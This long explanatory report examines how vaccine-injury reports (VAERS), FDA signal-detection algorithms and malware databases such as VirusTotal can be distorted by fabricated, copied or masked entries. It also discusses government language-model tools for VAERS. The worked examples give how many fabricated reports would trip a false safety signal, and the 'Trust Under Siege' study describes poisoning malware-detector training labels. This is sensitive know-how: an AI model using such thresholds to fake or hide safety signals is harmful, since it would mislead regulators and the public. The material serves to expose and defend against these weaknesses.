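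In July 1999 the CDC published an account of 15 infants who had developed intussusception after receiving RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. In this condition, one part of the intestine slides into another and blocks it. All 15 cases came from VAERS. As Jake Scott, a physician, recounts in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the CDC said the evidence suggested a causal link but did not establish one. It recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies that compared vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

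VAERS also picked up a rare clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine. US regulators paused that vaccine in April 2021 after six reported cases among more than 6.8 million doses. The dose count came from outside VAERS, and it allowed regulators to see how rare the disorder was. The system also flagged myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after the mRNA Covid-19 vaccines. The highest reported rate was in boys aged 16 and 17 after a second Pfizer-BioNTech dose. Chance alone would rarely produce such a concentration in one sex, one age group and one dose, so the pattern gave investigators more to go on than the total number of reports. (Whether the FDA's statistical methods hid other signals from Covid-19 vaccines is a separate dispute.)

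These successes involved distinctive conditions and small numbers of reports, but a small number of reports is also easier to fake. If 15 true reports can lead to a pause, 15 convincing fabrications might too, at least until investigators request the medical records. The agencies could make faking harder by waiting for more reports before acting, but if they had waited longer with RotaShield, more infants would have received the vaccine.

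### The government's language-model tool

In December 2023 the FDA began developing an in-house tool that applies a language model to VAERS. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes both the FDA and the CDC, describes the tool in *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, an entry in the government's inventory of AI projects. FDA reviewers would use it to run one-off queries and get output in the form they need. HHS classed the tool as affecting neither rights nor safety.

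A later HHS inventory, covering 2025 and released early in 2026, lists a more ambitious tool as not yet deployed. According to Wired's *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, the tool is meant to find patterns in VAERS data and generate hypotheses about the negative effects of vaccines.

Mistakes are easier to catch when the tool searches reports than when it suggests hypotheses. If a reviewer asks for all reports of seizures in children under two and the tool runs the wrong search, the reviewer can inspect the search and correct it. But a model asked for possible harms will probably offer some even if the reports reflect only coincidence and publicity. Reviewers could reduce this risk by also asking for other explanations for the reports, such as a lawsuit or a change in who files them.

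Developers could usefully test a tool on old reports. A good tool should pick out intussusception from the reports of 1999 and attribute many of the autism reports of the early 2000s to litigation. However, a modern language model's training data probably covers both episodes, so the model could give the right answer from memory. Developers would need to disguise the names of the vaccines and conditions, or use reports about less famous events.

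The experts Wired interviewed were cautious, but not all were hostile. Leslie Lenert, the founding director of the CDC's centre for public health informatics, was not surprised by the project, because government scientists had already used older language-processing software on VAERS for several years. Lenert said analysts should pair the reports with other data to determine the true risk. Jesse Goodman, a professor of medicine at Georgetown University who is unrelated to the 2006 study, thought a language model could detect safety problems nobody had noticed. He also expected "a lot of false alerts" and said people with several kinds of expertise would have to follow them up. This follow-up will be harder after the deep staffing cuts at the CDC.

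Paul Offit, a paediatrician and former CDC vaccine adviser, called VAERS a "noisy system" that could only generate hypotheses. Other experts worried that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, could use the tool's output to support his policies. Kennedy says the current system suppresses information about the true rate of side effects.

Officials can also overinterpret VAERS without AI. Lenert said some people at the FDA now treat it as more than an exploratory tool. Vinay Prasad, as head of the FDA's vaccine centre, reportedly wrote a memo that blamed Covid-19 vaccines for the deaths of at least ten children, without citing evidence. The deaths had been reported to VAERS, and FDA staff had already reviewed them. More than a dozen former FDA commissioners objected to the stricter rules that Prasad proposed on this basis. A language model could attach a fluent explanation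 to each report, making such a conclusion look better supported.

### Daily publication through AEMS

The FDA launched a combined platform, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), on 11 March 2026. The agency lists VAERS among the systems AEMS replaced, but people still file through the VAERS website under the same requirements. Others can now see the reports more quickly and easily. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026), by the chief medical officer of the Association of Immunization Managers, explains that the public dashboard refreshes daily. Users can search by vaccine or adverse event and download a list of cases.

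The FDA presents this as a way to widen public access, and outside researchers could notice a cluster sooner. Fiscus expects easier access to also produce more claims of vaccine injury, even though users must acknowledge warnings before they see the data. Those claims could prompt more people to file reports. The number of reports already rises and falls with media attention, and with daily updates a news story could affect the public count within days.

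Daily publication also creates problems for AI systems that use the data:

- A report may become public, and enter other people's copies of the data, before staff have obtained the medical records.
- The warnings appear in pop-up windows. A program that processes the downloaded list may never receive them, and neither would a model trained on it.
- Search results leave out much of the narrative. Goodman and Nordin needed a word search to find the reports linked to lawsuits, and a model that has only the vaccine, the event and the date cannot repeat that work.

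The CDC's older search tool, WONDER, is harder to use but has more of the narratives and outcomes. It now also includes follow-up reports, which can show that a patient recovered or that a diagnosis was wrong. However, software that treats each follow-up as a new case will count some patients twice.

Letting more people read the reports is different from giving them control of the original database. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre before Prasad, says his departure in 2025 was partly due to his attempts to stop Kennedy from getting unrestricted access to VAERS. According to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*, Marks had been willing to make the system more transparent. The public can check a government claim against a published copy only if they can trust that nobody has improperly altered the original.

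### The October 2026 plan and payment for reports

On 8 October 2026 HHS announced four measures on vaccine injuries. The National Institutes of Health had opened a clinic that week for people who report health problems after vaccination. HHS will require electronic health records to capture vaccine-related adverse events, and the CDC is updating VAERS so that people can file from a phone. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, proposed paying doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS.

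Kennedy presented the plan as a way to listen to patients and families instead of dismissing them. Daniel Salmon, a vaccine safety researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said that more research "would be very helpful" but had to be rigorous. Scott, in the CIDRAP article, supports making VAERS easier to use, since it captures only a fraction of what happens after vaccination and doctors have little time for its form. He objects to the clinic and the payments because, he argues, both collect people's beliefs about what caused an illness without verifying them, and will therefore increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise.

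Scott's argument seems stronger for the payments than for the clinic. Doctors at a clinic can examine patients and confirm that they have the illness they describe, which VAERS staff cannot do for most reports. But the clinic's doctors cannot tell how common the illness is among vaccinated people, because they see only those who come forward.

If doctors fail to report because they lack time, Medicare payments for that time should bring in cases that VAERS now misses. But Medicare mainly insures people aged 65 and over, so the payments would encourage reports about their vaccines far more than reports about children's. In the invented example above, a payment that raised the share of cases reported from 10 to 40 per cent would turn 10 reports into 40, just as publicity did. A model that compared vaccines could then rate those given to older people as suddenly more dangerous. It might also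 give the new reports extra weight because doctors wrote them.

How much the payment affects VAERS depends on what doctors must do to receive it. The payment appears to come from a July 2026 CMS proposal. The American Medical Association's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026) describes a new payment code for managing adverse effects of vaccines, and refers to visits to diagnose and treat them. If doctors can bill for these visits without filing a report, the effect may be small. If the payment requires a report, doctors will have a financial reason to file, and to suspect a vaccine in doubtful cases. Such filing would be strategic even if every symptom were real. CMS issued its final payment rules for 2027 on 4 November 2026, so payments could start in January if those rules kept the code.

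If each VAERS report stated whether the doctor was paid for it, analysts could compare paid with unpaid reports and see whether a rise in reports came from only one group. Without that field, neither a statistician nor a language model could easily separate the effect of the payment from a change in the vaccine's risk.

The requirement for electronic health records could help more than the other measures if researchers can use the records to count everyone who received a vaccine, including those who stayed well, and to follow similar people who did not receive it. Researchers could then calculate the rates that VAERS cannot provide. If the records only add a box for doctors to tick when they suspect a vaccine caused harm, researchers will just get more reports of suspected harm.

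## False alarms and hidden signals in automated report counting

Nobody can read every report in a database the size of VAERS, so regulators use algorithms to pick out pairs of a product and an event to examine more closely. Without a count of doses, these algorithms can only compare reports with other reports. If an unusually large share of one vaccine's reports mention seizures, the algorithm flags the pairing of that vaccine with seizures as a signal.

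A few fabricated reports can create a signal for a harmless product, and a flood of true reports about one product can hide a signal about another. The FDA faced the second problem in 2021, when reports about Covid-19 vaccines came to dominate VAERS, and its response is still disputed.

### The proportional reporting ratio

The simplest algorithm sorts all reports into four groups and counts them:

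| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| The product | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the event's share of the product's reports, divided by its share of all other reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

If 2 per cent of one vaccine's reports mention fainting, compared with 1 per cent of reports about other vaccines, the PRR is 2. This does not mean that the vaccine doubles the risk of fainting.

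Under the usual rule, a pair is a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the pair, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. To calculate chi-squared, the software works out what each of the four counts would be if the product and the event were unrelated. For each count, it squares the difference between the actual and expected values and divides by the expected value, then it adds up the four results. If the product and event are unrelated, chance produces a chi-squared of 4 or more less than one time in twenty.

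### A false alarm from three reports

Suppose a product has 500 reports, and one of them (0.2 per cent) concerns a certain event. Other products together have a million reports, and 2,000 of those (also 0.2 per cent) concern the same event. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first percentage divided by the second, so here it is 1.

Suppose someone now files three fabricated reports. The product then has four reports of the event out of 503, or 0.8 per cent. The PRR rises to 4.0 and chi-squared is 8.9, so the pair meets the rule. With only two fabricated reports, chi-squared would have been 3.97, just too low to meet it.

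The million other reports do not protect against a false alarm, because the expected number of reports of this event among the product's own 500 is only one. When the expected number is this low, chance can also cause a false alarm. About 2 per cent of such product-event pairs would have four or more reports by chance alone, so an agency that screened 10,000 of them would get roughly 190 signals even if no reports were fabricated.

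### Bayesian shrinkage

A product with four reports where one was expected has the same proportional reporting ratio (PRR), 4, as a product with 400 reports where 100 were expected, but chance is a plausible explanation only for the first. Bayesian shrinkage addresses this by pulling ratios based on few reports towards 1.

Let n be the number of reports of a pair, E the expected number, and λ the true ratio that analysts want to estimate. The model assumes that n follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random events, with mean λE. Analysts also choose a prior, which is a distribution for λ before they take the pair's own reports into account. A gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 2 has a mean of 1, so it treats an ordinary pair as the starting assumption. Once the reports are in, the distribution for λ is again a gamma, with shape 2 + n and rate 2 + E.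 Its mean is the shrunken ratio:

(2 + n) / (2 + E)

The effect is the same as starting every pair with two extra reports and two extra expected reports. A cautious analyst can then demand that the lower 5 per cent bound, the value that λ exceeds with 95 per cent probability under the model, reach 2. Applied to the same product, the two rules give these results:

| Fabricated reports | All reports of the event | PRR | Chi-squared | Shrunken ratio | Lower 5% bound |
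|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.97 | 1.7 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 8 | 7.9 | 48 | 3.3 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 9 | 8.9 | 63 | 3.6 | 2.05 |

With shrinkage, it takes eight fabricated reports to trigger a false alarm instead of three. Shrinkage also almost eliminates false alarms from luck, since nine reports where one was expected would occur by chance in only about one in a million pairs. But a determined person can still easily write eight reports. The model assumes that reports arrive independently, so the 95 per cent probability is invalid if one person wrote all eight. Nobody can tell this from the counts, so someone has to check who filed the reports.

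The stricter rule can also delay the discovery of real dangers. If almost nobody has reported an event before, E is close to zero. With this prior, six genuine reports then give a shrunken ratio of 4 but a lower bound of 1.99. An agency relying on the rule alone would wait for a seventh report, whereas US regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six.

### Masking

Shrinkage protects against small numbers in the product's own reports. Masking comes from the reports about everything else.

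Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports, of which 10 (1 per cent) concern a certain event. Other products have 100,000 reports, of which 300 (0.3 per cent) concern it. The PRR is 3.3 and chi-squared is about 16, so the drug and event are flagged as a signal. Then a widely used new product brings in another 100,000 reports, and 1,500 of them concern the same event. The comparison group now has 1,800 such reports out of 200,000, or 0.9 per cent. The drug's PRR falls to 1.1 and the signal disappears, although nothing about the drug or its reports has changed.

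All 1,500 reports may be true. Hiding the signal on purpose would take more work than creating one, because someone would have to fabricate roughly 200 reports about other products to push this PRR below 2.

Minor complaints about the product itself can have a similar effect. If publicity led people to file 700 more reports about the drug, all of them trivial, the event's share would drop from 10 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,700, and the PRR would fall to just under 2.

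Shrinkage does not correct masking because it allows for uncertainty in the observed count, while masking inflates the expected count. If the drug had ten times as many reports, 100 out of 10,000, small numbers would no longer be a concern. Before the new product arrives, the expected number is 30, the shrunken ratio is 3.2 and the lower bound is 2.7. Afterwards, the expected number is 90, the ratio is 1.1 and the bound is 0.93. Collecting more reports in the same proportions would make the ratio more precise but would not remove the error.

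Regression adjustment estimates the association of many products with an event at the same time. In this example, it would estimate that the event makes up about 0.3 per cent of reports in general and five times that share of the new product's reports. The software can then remove the new product's excess when it calculates the expected number for the drug, which returns to 3 for the original 1,000 reports. The ratio is 3.3 again, and shrinkage can be applied as before. A cruder solution is to leave the new product out of the comparison group.

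Both solutions depend on the reports that remain. If almost all reports concern a few new products, few are left for estimating what is normal, and those may involve very different patients.

### The FDA's Covid-19 vaccine analyses

The US agencies had planned to use two algorithms on VAERS reports about Covid-19 vaccines. According to *Consequences of underestimated statistical safety signals, potential risks and suspected adverse reactions* (Wiseman, 2026), testimony for a Senate hearing, the CDC was to calculate PRRs, while the FDA was to run Bayesian shrinkage with Oracle's Empirica Signal software, using a prior estimated from the data.

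The CDC did not calculate proportional reporting ratios (PRRs), its part of the monitoring, until 2022, more than a year after vaccinations began, according to StudyFinds' *FDA Warned COVID Vaccine Safety Tool Was Broken* (2026), a summary of an investigation in The BMJ. CDC staff considered the PRRs "basically redundant" given the FDA's work. Rochelle Walensky, then the CDC's director, later called the FDA's method "a more robust technique". It is more robust when there are few reports, but the Covid-19 vaccines had a great many.

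The FDA's method compared each vaccine with the whole database, including that vaccine's own reports, which limits how high the ratio can go. If a vaccine accounts for a share s of all reports, its ratio cannot exceed 1/s, even if every report of an event concerns that vaccine. For example, a vaccine with half of all reports cannot have a ratio above 2.

The limit is tighter when two similar vaccines have the same side effect. Suppose each vaccine accounts for 45 per cent of all reports, and the side effect is reported equally often for both and never for any other vaccine. Each vaccine then has 50 per cent of the side effect's reports against an expected 45 per cent, a ratio of only 1.1. The PRR for each vaccine separately would be only slightly higher, at 1.2.

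The FDA also adjusted its scores by year, so that a change in reporting over time would not look like a vaccine effect. In 2021, this meant comparing Covid-19 vaccine reports mainly with other reports from that year, most of which were also about Covid-19 vaccines. David Menschik, who worked on the FDA's vaccine surveillance, described this problem in emails about a draft paper that September. He wanted the paper to warn that the method could plausibly miss associations with the mRNA vaccines. Wiseman notes that the preprint included a warning about masking, but that the version in The Lancet omitted both the warning and the Bayesian analysis.

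### Szarfman and DuMouchel's alternative

Ana Szarfman, an FDA medical officer who had helped develop the agency's data-mining system, proposed a correction in early 2021. She worked with William DuMouchel, Oracle's chief statistician and the inventor of the FDA's Bayesian method. Their alternative, the Regression-Adjusted Gamma Poisson Shrinker, combines shrinkage with the regression adjustment described above.

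From March to July 2021 Szarfman sent colleagues the results, which the Office of Sen. Ron Johnson's *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report* (2026) summarises. One analysis listed 49 examples of extreme masking, about 25 of which were statistically significant signals that the FDA's method had missed. They included sudden cardiac death, Bell's palsy (paralysis of one side of the face) and pulmonary infarction (death of lung tissue from lack of blood). Other analyses gave higher values for heart attacks, blood clots and death.

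Marks, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, warned a colleague that this work could "create erroneous conflicts that feed in to anti-vaccination rhetoric". By May, officials had told Szarfman to "hold off on creating and sending data mining reports and analyses", and she was later told in messages to "cease and desist", according to *Senate Report* (Lucas, 2026).

In an October 2023 email that Wiseman reproduces, FDA official Narayan Nair wrote that the agency had known about masking before and during the pandemic. It considered it "problematic to use a brand new, possibly unvalidated tool" for vaccines under emergency authorisation, so it kept the method it used for all vaccines. Nair expected masking to ease as reports about other vaccines came in.

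The concern about validation has some merit. If an agency changes its algorithm in the middle of a vaccination campaign, it cannot easily tell whether a new signal comes from the vaccine or from the algorithm. It also doesn't know how many false alarms to expect from the new method. Wiseman replies that the correction was already available in the software the FDA used. That weakens the claim that it was brand new, but it may not have been tested on a mass vaccination campaign. The FDA could have run both methods and treated the new one as experimental. Concern about validation is a reason to test the method, but it does not explain why officials told Szarfman to stop.

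Szarfman and DuMouchel published their approach with Harpaz and others in the journal *Drug Safety* in June 2022. The Montana Medical Freedom Alliance's advocacy page *FAILURE TO DISCLOSE* quotes the paper's estimate that masking was roughly eight times as likely for Covid-19 vaccines as for others. According to Wiseman, the correction produced hundreds of additional signals.

Wiseman also compares the results of Harpaz and colleagues with the FDA's. Harpaz and colleagues examined 21 pairs, covering seven events for each of three vaccines. Even before correcting for masking, they found signals for eight pairs, only one of which the FDA had detected. Masking affected both analyses, so it does not by itself explain the gap. But Harpaz and colleagues also included foreign reports and used a threshold of 1 instead of 2, and either difference could explain it. A lower threshold also makes it easier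 to fabricate a signal. In the earlier example, it would take four fabricated reports to bring the lower bound to 1, compared with eight to bring it to 2.

### Would the correction have found myocarditis sooner?

Myocarditis is the best test of the dispute because later research confirmed that the mRNA vaccines can cause it. In an interview with Undark (2025), the biostatistician Jeffrey Morris gave the sequence of events. Israel first reported the risk in April 2021, other countries soon confirmed it, and the FDA added it to the vaccines' labels in June. US officials had announced a signal on 27 May, according to Wiseman, who also gives the dates on which Harpaz and colleagues' method would have produced one:

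| Vaccine | Corrected for masking | Corrected, with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 18 February 2021 | 5 February 2021 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | About 28 May 2021 | 5 March 2021 |

For the Pfizer vaccine, correcting for masking would not have been enough on its own, because the signal would still have appeared a day after the announcement. Detecting it in March would also have required the lower threshold, which would have produced more false alarms for other events. The case for a missed opportunity is stronger for Moderna, where the correction alone could have drawn attention to myocarditis three months earlier. But these dates come from a later analysis by people who already knew that myocarditis was worth examining, whereas in February 2021 it would have been one signal among many.

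vaxopedia.org (2026), in *The BMJ Is Once Again Providing Fuel for Anti-Vaccine Influencers*, offers another explanation for the timing. Israel vaccinated young people early, whereas the United States began mainly with high-risk groups and reached older teenagers and young adults in March and April. Myocarditis occurs mostly after the second dose, so a US signal in May is unsurprising. This fits the Pfizer dates well, but it does not account for a Moderna signal in February.

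### The CDC's results in 2022

When the CDC finally ran its PRR analysis, myocarditis, facial paralysis and ringing in the ears appeared as signals every time during a 13-week stretch in 2022. The FDA's method flagged none of them in those weeks, according to StudyFinds. The labels had already carried a myocarditis warning for about a year, so the CDC's result confirmed that the FDA's method could miss a known danger even with plenty of reports.

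The simpler formula, the PRR, outperformed the more sophisticated one here because only the PRR was used with a suitable comparison group. Wiseman explains that the CDC combined the Pfizer and Moderna reports and compared them with reports about non-Covid vaccines, so neither vaccine could mask the other's signal.

*Coverup* (Strom, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to both agencies, quotes The BMJ's finding that the same comparison also produced signals for hundreds of types of event under the CDC's criteria. Many of these signals could have causes other than vaccine harm. Older people received Covid-19 vaccines in large numbers, while infants receive many of the other vaccines in VAERS. Heart attacks and strokes will make up a larger share of reports about older people, even if the vaccine is harmless. Analysts can adjust for age, but it is harder to adjust for frailty or for the effect of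 publicity on reporting.

By 2024, some FDA officials were describing the newer regression method as "way more sensitive" than the existing one, according to Lucas. Sensitivity alone is not enough to recommend a method, since an algorithm that flagged every pair would be perfectly sensitive. To choose between the two methods, the agency would need to know how many of the extra signals were confirmed by studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people. According to vaxopedia.org, the vaccines are not linked to sudden cardiac death, Bell's palsy or pulmonary infarction, the three conditions that Johnson's office singled out. If so, these were false alarms, but that does not mean it was wrong to investigate them.

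### The Senate report, The BMJ and their critics

The emails became public mainly through the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, chaired by Ron Johnson, a Republican. On 29 April 2026 he released about 600 pages of records and an interim report by the majority's staff. According to Lucas, the staff wrote that officials had "ignored" the signals instead of warning the public or halting vaccine distribution for further investigation. But a halt would have been an extreme response to statistical signals alone, particularly to about 25 that nobody had yet followed up.

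The subcommittee did not present the matter neutrally. The title of its hearing that day accused health officials of having "purposely turned a blind eye" (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Unmasked*, 2026). The witnesses were Wiseman, a woman described as a Covid-19 survivor, and the science director of Children's Health Defense, a group critical of vaccines that Kennedy used to chair. Wiseman (2025) discloses work as an expert witness or consultant in legal cases about Covid-19 vaccine mandates and parental authority. Szarfman and DuMouchel also had a stake in a method they had developed, and Oracle sells the software. On the other side, Marks and his colleagues were defending a system they had publicly vouched for. The emails are better evidence than either side's account of them, although staff chose which ones to highlight.

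In September 2026, the BMJ published an investigation by the journalist David Willman. It opened with the claim, quoted by vaxopedia.org, that officials had embraced an algorithm "that they knew was broken and suppressed efforts to fix it". The emails support the charge that officials knew of the limitation and discouraged work on it. "Broken" is less accurate, because the algorithm could still detect signals that masking did not affect. Wiseman counts 163 such signals for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and complains that the FDA discussed them very little.

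Helen Petousis-Harris, a vaccinologist at the University of Auckland, agreed in *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026) that masking was a recognised problem. She said that if regulators understood it and still discouraged scientists from testing alternatives, "that deserves serious scrutiny". But she rejected the inference that the whole safety system had failed, or that the vaccines had caused hundreds of conditions. The FDA's algorithm missed myocarditis, but researchers identified it in 2021 through other analyses of VAERS and other surveillance systems.

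David Gorski, managing editor of the website Science-Based Medicine, was more hostile. In *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative* (2026), he accuses the journal of amplifying an old anti-vaccine story. His worry about how people will use the article is reasonable, since readers can easily mistake a hidden signal for a hidden injury. But the masking is still real, and Menschik and Nair had described the problem in their own emails.

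Petousis-Harris's point about the other systems is more reassuring about myocarditis, which is distinctive and was concentrated in young men, than about common conditions, where investigators may not know to look without a statistical signal. Menschik had cautioned colleagues against "placing excess value" on the absence of alerts, yet agency leaders cited the absence of signals when they assured the public that the vaccines were safe, according to StudyFinds. An AI system that receives only a list of signals could make the same mistake, because a pair missing from the list may be safe, masked or too rare to judge.

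Outside researchers also had less chance to notice the problem. In 2022 the agencies discussed limiting the distribution of the FDA's weekly results. One CDC official thought they might have asked the FDA to stop sending the results "because of the FOIAs", meaning Freedom of Information Act requests for the records.

Covid-19 reports can also mask signals for other vaccines, because they raise the expected numbers for all of them. Wiseman points out that Harpaz and colleagues warned of this in 2022. Nair's prediction that new reports would dilute the problem is plausible for later years, but a new source of reports could bring it back. If Medicare payments led doctors to file many true reports of heart problems in older patients, those reports could raise the expected number for heart problems and hide a signal for a vaccine given mainly to younger people.

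## False entries in malware and software vulnerability databases

Computer security companies share descriptions of software flaws and verdicts on whether files are malicious. They pool these for the same reason that airlines pool reports of near misses, although they are not quite incident reports, since a flaw or a file can be dangerous before it harms anyone. As with VAERS, anyone can submit material, but a false entry can do harm sooner because antivirus software may block a file without a person's approval.

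An expert can usually check a claim about a file or program directly, but can rarely do the same for a parent's report that a child fell ill after a vaccination. False entries have still spread, because checking takes time and many organisations assumed that someone else had done it.

### VirusTotal and the ten clean files

VirusTotal, a website owned by Google, runs an uploaded file through the scanners of more than 70 security companies and shows which scanners flag it as malicious. In return for their scanners, the companies receive new samples of malicious software (malware). A false positive occurs when a scanner flags a harmless file as malicious. If the file belongs to an operating system, the error can disable customers' computers.

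In January 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab told journalists in Moscow about an experiment on its competitors. According to the company's own account, Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, staff created 20 clean files and made Kaspersky's scanner falsely flag 10 of them. They then uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were also flagging those 10 files.

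Later accounts disagree about who made the files and how many there were. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) says a German computer magazine made ten files, but the magazine had run a separate test the year before Kaspersky's. It made one clean file, asked Kaspersky to flag it, and uploaded it. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then repeated the test with more files. Reports of "ten files" leave out the ten that Kaspersky did not flag.

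The figure of 14 is a maximum, and the rival company ESET, whose scanner did not flag the files, thought it exaggerated the problem. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), on ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity, points out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten files, and that at least one had called them "suspicious" rather than malicious. Kaspersky acknowledged that some verdicts probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are rules that flag a file for looking unusual. The ten files that Kaspersky did not flag could have shown how many. If other scanners had flagged those about as often, heuristics would explain the result, but Kaspersky's account gives no figures for them.

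ESET also raised the possibility of a longer-lasting effect. At least two scanners reportedly later flagged a trivial program built with the same tools and settings as Kaspersky's files. If a company had written a general rule because of the false verdicts, that rule could have flagged harmless software that nobody had uploaded.

Kaspersky blamed the copying on product tests. Magazines ordered cheap tests with hundreds of thousands of files, far more than the testers could examine, so testers classified many files partly by how many scanners flagged them. A company that correctly passed a clean file could therefore lose points because its competitors had wrongly flagged it. ESET thought changing the type of test would not help unless testers also checked their files. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint note on Securelist, researchers from the two companies agreed on the main points and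 added that VirusTotal's operator had never endorsed using the service to validate samples.

Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test without planting a false verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified files and explained that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged the files at first, and half of the products did a week later, although Dr.Web itself never had. If Sharov correctly remembered the test, which had taken place more than three years earlier, a false verdict can spread from an ordinary mistake by a few companies, without anyone planting it.

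### Copied verdicts as false confirmation

A user who sees 15 scanners flag a file will probably think that 15 companies have examined it. If 14 of them copied the first, only one company has. The results page looks the same in both cases, and each copied verdict makes the next company more likely to copy it too.

Copying between scanner companies can make false labels much more common, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each of 70 scanners wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean files, and a researcher labels a file malicious if at least five scanners flag it. If the scanners make their mistakes independently, only about one clean file in 1,400 will get the wrong label. But if four of the companies copy everything that a fifth flags, each of the fifth company's mistakes produces five flags, which is enough to label the file malicious. At least one clean file in 100 then gets the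 wrong label.

In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal and found that 50 treated a file as malicious if a single scanner flagged it. The team also had 65 scanners recheck 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Some groups of scanners gave verdicts so strongly correlated that researchers should not treat them as independent.

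*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reports that the same research identified five such groups and found widespread copying. The evidence for copying is that when one scanner changes its verdict, another soon follows. Timing alone cannot rule out more innocent explanations. According to *MalDICT* (2023), scanners also agree because one company owns several products or licenses its technology to others. In that study's dataset, 11 products used the BitDefender engine to varying degrees. Licensing is honest, but verdicts that come largely from one engine are not independent.

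### The sabotage allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly tricking competitors into flagging important clean files as malicious. The alleged attacks took place off and on for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013, and the alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees said that staff altered copies of common programs to look infected and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. A rival's scanner that learned to flag the altered copy might then flag the genuine program too. They also said that the co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals for copying.

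Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the allegation "meritless and simply false". It said the 2010 experiment was different because the company had made it public and had used files that no customer needed. Kaspersky also told Reuters that it had been a victim itself in November 2012, when an unknown party manipulated it into misclassifying files from China's Tencent, Russia's Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform. Antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss such incidents but, according to Kaspersky, never found out who was responsible.

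There is good evidence that someone carried out such attacks. In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that their antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's malware research, took about six hours to find that this happened because someone had inserted malicious code into a legitimate file, and the original looked too similar to the altered version. His team later found thousands of files altered in this way. AVG's former technology chief described about four waves of such files a year for four years, ending in early 2013.

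The evidence about who did it is much weaker. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and an Avast executive suspected malware writers who "wanted to have some fun". Two weeks after the first article, Reuters reported on emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky apparently proposed "rubbing out" AVG, a method he said had worked against a Chinese competitor years before. His company replied that the emails might not be legitimate. Even if genuine, they would show that he wanted to attack AVG but, as Reuters notes, not that he did.

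Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, because "our systems were based on trust" and the industry needed to fix that regardless of who was responsible. AVG said the bad samples stopped after it introduced filters and improved its detection engine. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it.

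### VirusTotal verdicts as training labels

VirusTotal also supplies training data for AI. Developers of machine-learning malware detectors need many labeled files, and commonly label a file malicious if enough VirusTotal scanners flag it. A detector trained on a false verdict can then wrongly flag other files.

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added small, inactive pieces of known malware to harmless Android apps. On average, 20 scanners then flagged each altered app. The researchers trained several detectors using 40,000 apps, with some of these mislabelled samples included. When 1 per cent of the training data was mislabelled, the detectors' performance fell by 15 per cent at settings that allow few false alarms. Mislabelling 0.015 per cent of the data was enough to make a detector wrongly flag one chosen app, and in some configurations that meant five altered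 copies.

The scanners correctly recognised a piece of known malware, but the app as a whole did nothing harmful, so the false label required neither copying nor a careless scanner. Requiring more scanners to agree would not have helped much, since 20 already did. The team also found it hard to remove the mislabelled files without making the detectors worse. These detectors sort apps into two classes, so the percentages do not apply to language models that learn from incident narratives. The experiment does show that a wrong but widely trusted label can damage a later system, even if every organisation involved acts in good faith.

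### What VirusTotal changed

In February 2015, before the Reuters articles, VirusTotal (2015) announced a project to stop mistaken verdicts from spreading from one antivirus company to another. Large software companies provide data on their own files, and VirusTotal marks those files as coming from a trusted source. If a scanner flags one, VirusTotal leaves that verdict out of the total and notifies the scanner's maker. It also tags the file when it sends the file to antivirus companies. After one week, with only Microsoft taking part, the project had led companies to fix more than 6,000 false positives.

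This protects popular programs, for which a false positive would do the most damage. But VirusTotal asked only very large developers to join, so a small company's program could still accumulate copied verdicts.

VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (May 2016) introduced new rules. Scanning companies must contribute their own scanner to the public site to get other companies' results through VirusTotal's data service, and new scanners need a certification or independent reviews. VirusTotal also reminded antivirus companies not to copy each other's verdicts "without any other scrutinizing on their side".

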